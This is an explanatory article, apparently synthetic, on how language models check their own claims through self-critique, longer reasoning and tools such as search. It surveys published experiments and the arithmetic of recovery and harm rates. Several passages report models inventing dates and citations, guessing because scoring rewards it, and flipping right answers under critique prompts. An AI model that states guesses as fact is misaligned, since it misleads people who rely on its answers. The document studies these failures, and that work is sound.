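# How language models check their claims against established knowledge: self-critique, long reasoning and external tools

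## How a language model can check its own claims

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. In its basic form, it writes an answer piece by piece from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and does not compare the answer with a reference work. Some answers are therefore fluent but false. To catch these before giving a final answer, the model can criticise its draft, reason at greater length, or use a tool such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a proof checker (a program that tests every step of a mathematical proof).

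### A disputed date

Suppose someone asks a model for the date of the Battle of the Boyne, in which William III defeated James II in Ireland. The model answers 12 July 1690, but an encyclopedia gives 1 July 1690.

Self-critique is the check that takes the least compute. The model receives its own answer with an instruction to look for mistakes, and writes an assessment. If the answer dates the Battle of the Boyne to 12 July, the model may recall that Orange Order parades mark the battle on that day every year and count that as confirmation, or it may recall 1 July and change the date. Either way, it uses only information it already had.

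A longer chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, gives the model more chances to recall relevant facts. It might produce both dates, identify the eleven-day gap, and connect it with a change of calendar, or it might just repeat 12 July in more words.

A web search brings in something new. The military history site Royal Irish puts the battle on 1 July 1690 in the Julian calendar, and explains the second date by a recalculation after the Gregorian calendar replaced the Julian in 1752. The model still has to decide what to do with this. A hasty revision swaps 12 July for 1 July and drops the calendar. A careful one keeps it, and could run the conversion in a code interpreter, which returns 11 July, a date that neither the model nor the encyclopedia gave. (The calendars stood ten days apart in 1690 and eleven by 1752, and the extra day produces the 12 July of the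 parades.)

Alternatively, the model can express doubt by saying that the battle took place in July 1690 but that sources differ on the day. That answer is less precise than the first, but it is true for every date the sources give.

### Answer, feedback, revision

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, divides correction into three stages. The model produces an initial response, the model or another source gives feedback on it, and the model then writes a refined response using the question, the first response and the feedback. Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona, interviewed for *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* in Communications of the ACM, compares this with how people draft a solution, get feedback from reflection or from elsewhere, and revise. Some methods skip the feedback and just ask the model for a better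 answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues used both designs in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). They had the model revisit its answer directly for logic puzzles and word games, and write a critique first for harder reasoning questions.

The more important difference is where the feedback comes from. In intrinsic self-correction, the model supplies it without any new information from outside. Self-Refine, as Stav and colleagues describe it, repeats a round of open-ended critique and revision, while Chain-of-Verification has the model draft specific questions about its own answer. Whatever the prompt, the model draws on its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from its weights. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that this knowledge can be incomplete or out of date, and that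 it can contradict itself or a document the model has been given. A contradiction between parametric knowledge and a source, or between two sources, is called a knowledge conflict, as in the Boyne case.

External feedback comes from a tool, a document, a person or another model. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that checks a finished passage against documents. It writes search questions about the passage's claims, fetches web pages, and has a language model judge whether the passage and each page imply the same answer. Where they disagree, the model rewrites the conflicting words and tries to leave the rest unchanged. One worked example in the prompts concerns the nasal cycle, in which airflow alternates between the nostrils. The original passage gives the interval between switches during sleep as about 45 minutes, while the article found by the search gives about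 two hours and cites a small 2016 study. The revised passage gives two hours, although the procedure does not assess the quality of the study.

Experimenters can also base feedback on the known correct answer, which is called oracle feedback. Kamoi and colleagues class such designs as unrealistic because nobody has the correct answers in real use. The distortion can be easy to miss. For example, RCI prompting, one method they examine, used the known answers to leave correct responses unchanged, so it could never make a correct response wrong.

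A claim that "self-correction works" means little unless the reader knows where the feedback came from, and a method's name is a poor guide to that. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) sorts methods into intrinsic, external and fine-tuned (those that rely on extra training), and lists one called Reflexion under both intrinsic and external. Kamoi and colleagues point out that Reflexion generated its feedback by comparing the model's answer with the known correct answer.

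*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides tools by what they return. Evidence tools, such as web search, return often noisy, unstructured material that the model must judge. Verification tools, such as code interpreters, calculators and symbolic solvers, return a definite result. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds programming tools such as compilers, type checkers and tests. It also describes AgentCoder, a system in which one agent (a model that acts in repeated steps) writes a program, another designs tests for it and a third runs them. A definite result can still be factually wrong if the input is wrong. For example, if the model mistakenly enters 12 July 1690 as the Julian date of the Battle of the Boyne, a code interpreter will always convert it to 22 July in the Gregorian calendar.

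### Checking inside the chain of thought

A reasoning model can run much of this loop within one response. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to models that write out their thinking before the final answer, with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the leading examples. Developers often train these models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, a simple program scores each outcome, usually as right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones.

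A chain of thought can run to many pages because the problem needed many steps, yet contain no checking. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning from checking by locating each candidate answer in the chain. The steps up to the first candidate are forward reasoning, and the steps after it are reflection, in which the model re-examines an answer it has already reached. If a model writes 12 July, goes over the change of calendar and then writes 1 July, only the part about the calendar is reflection.

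In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and the system takes the most common answer. Kamoi and colleagues do not count this as self-correction because it does not refine any answer. Disagreement among the samples can still be informative. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Asked for the date of the Battle of the Boyne, it may answer 12 July, the date of the commemorative parades, ten times out of ten.

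### The four outcomes of a revision

If every answer is either right or wrong, a revision can end in four ways.

| | Revised answer right | Revised answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | stays right | harmful flip |
| **First answer wrong** | helpful flip | stays wrong |

The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Because these are shares of different groups, whether revision raises overall accuracy depends partly on how many of the first answers were right. Published figures do not always use these denominators. Stav and colleagues, for example, report each of the four outcomes (right or wrong, before and after revision) as a percentage of all questions.

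Kang and colleagues split the last cell in two, according to whether the model repeats its wrong answer or gives a different wrong one. The distinction is useful because a model that replaces one invented birthday with another has changed its answer without correcting it. The table also has no category for a model that withdraws its answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses to a question with a single right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. Changing an error to "I don't know" is an improvement that a count of right answers will miss, while changing a right answer to "I don't know" is a different kind of loss from changing it to an error.

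Whether a flip counts as helpful or harmful depends on the answer key. A change from 12 July to 1 July is a helpful flip if the key has 1 July, but a harmful one if someone compiled the key from the dates of parades and it has 12 July.

### Truth, support and confidence

Three questions about a claim run together easily. Is it true? Does a source support it? Does the model's confidence fit its accuracy?

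Support is the easiest of the three to test, and people often mistake it for truth. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) explicitly instructs human raters to ignore whether the source document is correct and judge only whether the answer represents it accurately. For the same reason, Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" for their own system. A claim with a source can still be false because the source is wrong, and a search may find no source for a true claim.

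In its broad sense, "hallucination" means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, for plausible but false statements. *HalluScan* (2026) distinguishes factual hallucination, which contradicts established world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the text the model was given. *HalluLens* (2025) objects to earlier classifications that treat hallucination and poor factual accuracy as one problem. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the raters counted false statements, unsupported ones or both.

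Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 90 percent confidence and ninety of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. A single answer, such as the one about the Boyne, can't show whether a model is calibrated. Calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can say so, whereas a model with some knowledge of Māori has to work out how confident to be. Calibration helps with checking because a model can search when its confidence is low and skip the search when its confidence is high.

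A model that doubts its answer can abstain, meaning it declines to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats abstention as a spectrum that includes partial forms, in which the model hedges but still answers. Commonly, the model is designed to abstain when its confidence falls below a set threshold. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts a reply as abstention if it points out a fault in the question, but doesn't count a direct answer without any caveat. A model can also choose a middle course between abstaining and answering fully by making a vaguer claim. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". Similarly, a model unsure of the exact date of the Battle of the Boyne could answer "July 1690".

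### What counts as established knowledge

Checking a claim means comparing it with something, usually established knowledge, which is what reliable references or the relevant experts accept at a given time. These standards vary widely in strength. No serious source disputes a settled fact, such as that the Battle of the Boyne was fought in 1690. An entry in a reference work reports such facts, but it can contain a misprint or fall out of date. Expert consensus is a judgement based on evidence, and it changes when the evidence does. A formal proof is the strongest standard because a proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the axioms, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original claim.

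When a model's answer contradicts established knowledge, the model may be wrong, the source may be wrong, or the answer may be new. The model's error is the natural first guess, at least for a well-documented fact. But if a model produces a valid proof of a conjecture that every encyclopedia lists as open, the model is right and the encyclopedias are out of date. Searching more references will not settle that case, because none of them includes the proof yet, but a proof checker might.

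Two sources that seem to conflict can both be right. History Ireland's *‘TIME OUT OF JOINT’* describes two sources that seemed to disagree about the year of the massacre at Mullaghmast. A writer in March 1578 had called it recent, although it took place in January 1577. The year then began on 25 March, so the two dates were only about twelve weeks apart. A check that only compares digits would report an error here and "correct" a true statement. When a model finds a knowledge conflict, it should consider what could explain it, then look for evidence that shows which explanation is right.

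### What kinds of evidence there are

Whether models do any of this well is mostly an empirical question, and there are several kinds of evidence. Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how high the harm rate can get before revision stops helping, but it can't show that a real model meets those assumptions.

Controlled experiments give the best evidence that a check caused a change, because they vary the check while keeping the model and the questions the same. However, their questions mostly have one agreed answer, unlike much of what people ask. These experiments can also overstate the benefit of a check. Kamoi and colleagues point out that some systems, including RARR, use search only after the first answer. A gain in such a test may show that search helps, but it cannot show that searching after the first answer and then revising works better than searching before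 it.

Measurements of confidence show whether a model's stated certainty tracks its accuracy across many answers, but not whether any particular answer is right. Error rates of deployed systems come closest to measuring ordinary use, but the model, the search engine and the hidden instructions all differ between products, so it is hard to tell which of them produced an error. Developers' documents are evidence of how a company intends its model to behave. When they report test results, the company has usually evaluated its own model.

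Case reports prove that something can happen, often in detail that an average would lose. The three wrong birthdays, for example, show that a model can invent a date even when told to answer only if it knows, but not how often this happens.

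## What theory predicts about checking

Revision can repair only the answers that were wrong and spoil only the ones that were right. Three numbers therefore settle what a second pass does to accuracy: the initial accuracy *a*, the recovery rate *r* and the harm rate *h*. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) describes this as an exact accounting identity. It holds for any model, any check and any set of questions, as long as the first and revised answers are scored by the same right-or-wrong rule.

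### Why a better model gains less

Suppose a check has a recovery rate of 35 percent and a harm rate of 5 percent. If a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, the check repairs 14 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 3 of the right ones, so accuracy rises by 11 points. If the model starts with 90 right answers, the same check repairs 3.5 and spoils 4.5 on average. Accuracy falls by 1 point because there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports similar rates for Llama-3.1-70B on a set of yes/no questions. Recovery was 35.0 percent and harm was 5.4 percent, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points from 89 percent.

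A second pass leaves accuracy unchanged when *r*/*h* = *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* is the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) and *h* is the harm rate (the share of correct answers made wrong). Reitich calculates that the recovery rate must therefore be 3 times the harm rate at an initial accuracy of 75 percent, and 19 times at 95 percent. A model at 95 percent will lose accuracy whenever its harm rate is above 1/19 (about 5.3 percent), even if it corrects every mistake.

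Solving for *a* instead gives *r*/(*r* + *h*), which is 87.5 percent in the example. The check raises accuracy below that level and lowers it above. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula by which repeated revision would settle at that level if the same rates applied to every question in every round. The weaker model would go from 60 percent to 71, then 77.6, then 81.6, while the stronger one would fall from 90 to 89 and then 88.4. Both rates should drift, though, because the first round presumably repairs the easiest mistakes and spoils the least secure right answers.

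*The Calibration Floor* (2026) models a system that revises an answer only when the model's confidence in it falls below a set level. The recovery rate is then the share of wrong answers that the system revises, multiplied by the share of those revisions that fix the answer. The harm rate is the share of right answers that it revises, multiplied by the share of those revisions that make the answer wrong. The 35 percent recovery rate could come from revising 70 percent of wrong answers and fixing half of them, and the 5 percent harm rate from revising 10 percent of right answers and making half of them wrong. If a better confidence signal halved the share of right answers revised, the harm rate would fall to 2.5 percent. The model that starts at 90 percent accuracy would then gain 1.25 points instead of losing 1, without getting any better at fixing mistakes. Revising right answers is especially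 harmful on open-ended questions, where almost any change to a right answer makes it wrong.

Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to work out how often revision spoils right answers and how often it repairs wrong ones. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183 after revising without outside help. Reitich points out that it could have spoiled 8 answers and repaired none, spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 of its mistakes, or anything in between. He also treats the two rates as properties of a particular check on particular tasks, not of the model. A harm rate measured on school maths may therefore be a poor guide to how often checking spoils a correct historical date, such as that of the Battle of the Boyne.

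### What rereading cannot supply

If a fact is missing from a model's weights, rereading the answer cannot put it there. A critique depends only on the question, the draft and the weights, plus some randomness in how the model picks words. When none of these carries information about the fact, the critique can't carry any either. (Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality.)

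If a model has no information about someone's birthday, all 365 dates are equally likely, so its first guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it then rejects that guess and picks a different date at random, the recovery rate is 1/364 and the harm rate is 100 percent. The two terms of the formula cancel, so the chance of being right stays at 1 in 365, even after ten more rounds.

The argument is sound but narrower than it first appears. It holds only if the request to revise also carries no information, and a user who asks "are you sure?" only after wrong answers reveals that the answer was wrong. The argument also doesn't rule out a critique that ends in "I don't know", because a model can recognise that it is guessing a birthday without knowing the correct date.

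This argument also does not apply when a model has the knowledge but did not use it. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Models process text in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count directly, but R1 could still write out the spelling and count from that.

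A logic puzzle contains everything needed to check its answer. Suppose five people sit in a row and eight clues restrict who sits where. There are 120 possible orders, but testing one takes only eight comparisons. A model that has put Anna next to Ben can reread the clue that rules this out and see the mistake. It can't check someone's birthday this way, because judging whether 3 July is right requires the same fact as producing the right date.

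An answer that is easy to check can still be hard to find. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms at once that they are factors of 8,051, but finding them takes a search, and for numbers with hundreds of digits the search can become impractical. In the formula's terms, a model facing such a problem can have a good chance of noticing an error but a poor chance of repairing it. OpenAI's preprint gives decrypting a coded message as an example of a question whose answer is too hard to compute, and treats "I don't know" as a valid reply.

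### From errors in judging to errors in writing

Checking an answer depends on telling valid answers from invalid ones. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a link between this ability and the ability to write valid answers. Their article is the *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

They start with a finite collection of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are errors, and a model trained only on valid ones. They then set up a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The task is to say which items are valid. The model does not write an opinion on them. An item counts as judged valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/E. The theorem is

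generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ

where δ is the gap between how often the model produces texts above that threshold and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The Kalai proof treats the two possible mistakes separately. An error passes as valid only if the model generates it with probability above 1/E, which is at least twice its weight in the test. A valid text fails if its probability is below that threshold. If δ is small, the model generates texts below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training distribution. The valid texts among them have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest must be errors.

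The unknown birthday shows how close the bound can get to the model's real error rate. Suppose the model has to name a date and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. With one valid answer and 364 errors, the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The test therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half its items wrong. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, and the model's real error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7 percent.

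Random guessing gets half the test right, so the judging error is at most about 50 percent, while the generation error can reach 100 percent. The factor of 2 therefore does not mean that judging is twice as easy as writing.

For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete prediction: the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The bound is rough because the full theorem subtracts several terms, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. That term alone is about 12 points for a million examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million, so the prediction is useful only for large training sets. Models are also notorious for inventing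 references to books and articles, even though these usually appear in many places. The theorem permits this, since it sets only a minimum, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

The theorem supports only limited conclusions about checking. It assumes flawless training data, a clean split between valid texts and errors, and a small δ. A small δ is a reasonable assumption after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but later training can break it. Kalai and colleagues expect a model that avoids hallucination to be poorly calibrated in the sense that δ measures, though it could still be well calibrated in the sense used so far, where stated confidence matches accuracy. The judge in the theorem is also a cut-off on the model's own probabilities, so the theorem gives no success rate for a critique written in words.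 Finally, under these assumptions, the inequality implies that a model that judges badly must also write badly, but it leaves open whether a model that judges well writes well. A second pass has the most to offer when a model judges well but writes badly.

### When answering pays

On an ordinary test, a model scores higher on average by keeping a guess than by withdrawing it, even if it can recognise that it is guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. OpenAI's preprint proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with the other scores unchanged.

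If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* leaves *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore pays only when *p* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 at 75 percent and 9 at 90 percent. (The preprint misprints the second of these as 2, and the *Nature* version has it right.)

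Penalizing wrong answers changes which checks look worthwhile. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a check makes it withdraw 6 of its 10 wrong answers along with 3 right ones. Accuracy falls from 90 to 87 percent, so the check seems harmful. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and a withdrawn answer scores 0, the total rises from 60 points to 75 because the model makes 4 errors instead of 10.

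Kalai and colleagues found the same reversal in practice. They gave four models from 2025 a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Their check had a model answer twice, compare the answers, and abstain if it judged them inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the check reduced GPT-5's errors but lowered its score from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated rules equivalent to a penalty of 1, the check raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. The comparison covers one simple check and one set of questions, so it is better evidence about the effect of scoring than about how well models should be expected to do in general.

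The article acknowledges that its scoring rule has practical limits. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that does is less like ordinary use. The categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude, with no place for an answer like "probably July". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the analysis names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes of hallucination but does not separate them empirically. This matters when choosing a remedy, because a new scoring rule will not supply a missing fact, and a model with a search engine is still rewarded for guessing when the search finds nothing.

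Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI says it is not, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The OpenAI preprint gives the deliberately trivial example of a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination.

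Much of the disagreement depends on whether the system has to answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) considers undecidable domains, in which no program can answer every question correctly. A standard example is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running. A system forced to give a definite answer to every such question must sometimes be wrong. Abstaining avoids these errors but may sharply reduce the set of questions with guaranteed correct answers. OpenAI's reply is therefore correct, but its trivial system avoids errors by abstaining so often that it is nearly useless. The impossibility results do not establish the more interesting quantity, which is how many questions a model can still answer at a tolerable error rate.

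### When the model and a source disagree

Looking something up brings in new information, but the source can be wrong too. Suppose that on some kind of question the model is right 80 percent of the time and the source 95 percent. Assume that their errors are independent, each question has one right answer, and when both are wrong they give different wrong answers. The table shows the share of all questions that end in each kind of disagreement, with a weaker source for comparison.

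| | Source right 95% of the time | Source right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Source right, model wrong** | 19% | 14% |
| **Model right, source wrong** | 4% | 24% |
| **Both wrong** | 1% | 6% |
| **All disagreements** | 24% | 44% |

The first entry is 0.95 × 0.20, and the others are calculated the same way. If the model and the source disagree, one of these rows must apply. With the better source, the source is right with probability 19/24 (about 79 percent) and the model with probability 4/24 (about 17 percent). With the weaker source, the model is more likely to be right, at about 55 percent compared with about 32 percent for the source. Always deferring to the weaker source would therefore make the model less accurate.

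The disagreement is some evidence against even the better source, so the probability that its answer is right falls from the usual 95 percent to 79. Under the scoring rule above, the model should give that answer if the threshold is 75 percent, but say that it doesn't know if the threshold is 90.

The 80 percent is an average, and the model may have better information about a particular question. If its confidence is well calibrated and is 99 percent for this answer, the same calculation gives the model about an 83 percent chance of being right and the source about a 16 percent chance. The result depends on that calibration, because a model with inflated confidence would make the same calculation and wrongly reject a good source.

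If the model and the source never make the same mistake, they must be right whenever they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence when they share mistakes, for example because both learned from the same erroneous web page. Suppose the model is still right on 80 percent of questions and the source on 95 percent, but they give the same wrong answer on 4 percent and are never both wrong otherwise. They are then both right on 79 percent of questions and agree on 83 percent, so when they agree they are right 79/83 of the time, or about 95.2 percent. The source alone is right 95 percent of the time, so the model's agreement adds almost nothing.

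The model and the source now disagree on 17 percent of questions, and the source is right in 16 of every 17 disagreements. When the source is wrong, the model usually repeats the mistake, so most disagreements come from mistakes that only the model makes. The model should therefore defer to the source more often than if their errors were independent, and treat agreement as weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

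Shared errors are an obvious worry for self-critique, because the same weights produce both the answer and the assessment. They also affect searches that return several websites copied from one encyclopedia, since five such pages can provide no more evidence than one.

Theory does not predict how common this is, or what the recovery and harm rates are for a given check. Measuring the accuracy of the model and the source separately is not enough to find out how common it is. In both examples with the better source, the model is 80 percent accurate and the source 95 percent, yet agreement between them is conclusive in one and nearly worthless in the other. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to score the model and the source on the same questions, using an answer key that does not come from the source.

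## Experiments in which models critique their own answers

Researchers measure recovery and harm rates by having a model answer a question, prompting it to review the answer, and scoring both versions. The first reports, in 2023, were encouraging, and researchers have kept returning to two methods from that year.

### Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and then rewrites the answer using the feedback. The last two steps repeat up to four times. The feedback prompt includes examples of comments that name a particular fault and propose a fix. In one case, the model had written a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. In its feedback, the model called the loop slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it used in the rewritten program.

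On most of the seven tasks, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved their answers a great deal. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its own refined chat replies to its first ones 74.6 percent of the time. School maths was the exception, with gains of 0.2 points or less for all three models. ChatGPT got about a quarter of the maths problems wrong, yet its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases, so it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points, so the models could evidently correct some answers that they had failed to recognise as wrong.

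Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced the open-ended critique with factual questions. For example, if someone asks for politicians born in New York, the model's draft might include Hillary Clinton. The model then writes a check question for each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers the questions, and writes a new list. Clinton was born in Chicago, so the new list should omit her. The model does all of this from memory, without a search engine.

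Models tend to repeat mistakes that are already in their prompt, so the researchers also tested whether hiding the draft while the model answered its check questions would help. They gave Llama 65B 56 questions that each asked for people of a given profession born in a given city. In the first lists, 17 percent of the names were right. This rose to 29 percent when the model wrote and answered its check questions with the draft in view, and to 36 percent when it answered them without the draft. A yes/no question can also reintroduce a mistake, because it contains the claim being checked. On a harder set of lists, open questions worked better than yes/no questions, and in a few examples ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained.

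Llama answered about 70 percent of the individual check questions correctly, so it had knowledge that its own lists contradicted. (The comparison with 17 percent is loose, because recalling where a named politician was born is easier than naming politicians born in a given city.)

The revised lists were more accurate but also shorter. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, while the number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. The pattern was milder for biographies. With an added step that compared each check answer with the draft, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9 to 71.4 percent, but the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these figures gives a drop from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 supported facts per biography and from 7.3 to 3.5 unsupported ones. Most readers would accept that loss for the gain in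 accuracy, but the gain came mainly from deleting doubtful claims, and the model replaced few of them with correct ones.

### Revision with and without the right answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether earlier gains from self-correction depended on oracle feedback. They had each model answer a question, then review its answer and answer again up to twice. In one condition, they used the known answers to stop the model as soon as it was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The questions covered school maths, common sense, and facts that the model had to recall from memory and combine.

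| Percentage right | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised twice, no known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, maths** | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| **GPT-3.5, common sense** | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| **GPT-3.5, recalled facts** | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| **GPT-4, maths** | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| **GPT-4, common sense** | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| **GPT-4, recalled facts** | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

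Every gain in the middle column is a loss in the last column. Stopping when the model is right protects its right answers, but it also tells the model that any answer it has to revise is wrong, which is valuable information on multiple-choice questions. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that picked at random among the untried options would fix half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise accuracy to about 88 percent, close to the 89.7 percent that GPT-3.5 reached with its critiques.

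The size of the losses depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on common-sense questions came after it was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In one maths example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a month of yogurt costs $75, then wrote that it had made a mistake when given this instruction. When Huang and colleagues asked the newer GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its score fell by half a percentage point on each test after two rounds, or one question out of 200. Such small drops are weak evidence that review does harm, but the results show no benefit either.

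Reviewing an answer also takes extra calls to the model, which could instead be used for self-consistency, where the model answers several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared self-consistency with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. On school maths, GPT-3.5 got 76.7 percent right with one response, 83.0 percent with a nine-response debate, and 88.2 percent with self-consistency over nine responses. The experiment did not include a single model critiquing its own answers, but separate results suggest that this would also do worse than self-consistency. A slightly later version of GPT-3.5 scored 75.1 percent after one round of review, which takes three calls, while self-consistency with three responses scored 82.5 percent.

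### Faults in the positive studies

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed earlier positive studies and concluded that no major one showed a model correcting itself through prompting alone, under fair conditions, on general tasks. Some had used oracle feedback. Others had started from a needlessly weak first answer. For some tasks, Self-Refine used first prompts whose instructions or examples did not match the task, and gave the proper instructions only at the revision stage. Studies of harmful replies often had the same flaw, because their first prompts did not ask for a harmless reply. Some studies also lacked a strong comparison, such as self-consistency with the same number of calls.

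Huang and colleagues show how much a weak first prompt can distort the measured benefit of revision. In one Self-Refine task, the model must write text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. ChatGPT's score rose from 44 to 67 percent after revision, but the original first prompt did not clearly require the text to include every concept. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first attempt scored 81.8 percent, and revision lowered the score to 75.1 percent. The original gain came from the model learning during revision what the task required.

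Kamoi and colleagues accept that self-correction works where checking is much easier than answering. They count Chain-of-Verification as an example, because the model can check each name in a list separately. They also include puzzles such as the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24 and can easily confirm a solution. For other tasks, they identify feedback as the bottleneck, because models revise well when they receive reliable feedback but rarely produce it themselves.

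### Logic puzzles and expert questions

If the benefit of a second pass depends on how easily a model can check its answer, it should help most on tasks where the model can test the answer against the question. Stav and colleagues compared such tasks with others, using five models and without using known answers. Their logic puzzles ask for true and false values that make a formula true, which a model can check by substitution. The hardest answers to check were those to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge and reasoning.

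| | Puzzles, before and after | Exam, before and after | Right exam answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Large** | 34.6 → 65.0% | 9.5 → 12.5% | 63% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 75.6 → 93.6% | 11.0 → 13.5% | 77% |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 78.6 → 92.7% | 13.5 → 20.0% | 63% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite** | 60.7 → 82.9% | 16.5 → 23.5% | 52% |
| **Gemini Pro** | 97.0 → 100% | 34.2 → 35.4% | 27% |

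(The last row combines Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam. The last column divides harmful flips by the share of first answers that were right.)

Accuracy rose in every row, but the changed answers show two different processes. On the puzzles, changes from right to wrong never exceeded 2.1 percent of all items. Mistral Large corrected half of its wrong answers there and changed only 6 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, which suggests that it could tell which answers were right. On the exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and changed 77 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because it started with so few right answers.

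Some of the exam gains may have little to do with checking. Random guessing on a question with five options succeeds 20 percent of the time, and four of the five models initially scored below that. Those models could improve by replacing their answers almost at random. Of the five gains, only those of DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite were statistically significant.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of harmful flips, changing right answers to wrong ones on 13.25 percent of all items in the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It changed wrong answers to right ones on 12.75 percent, so its accuracy fell only slightly, from 35.0 to 34.5 percent. The same model did worse after revision in the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns.

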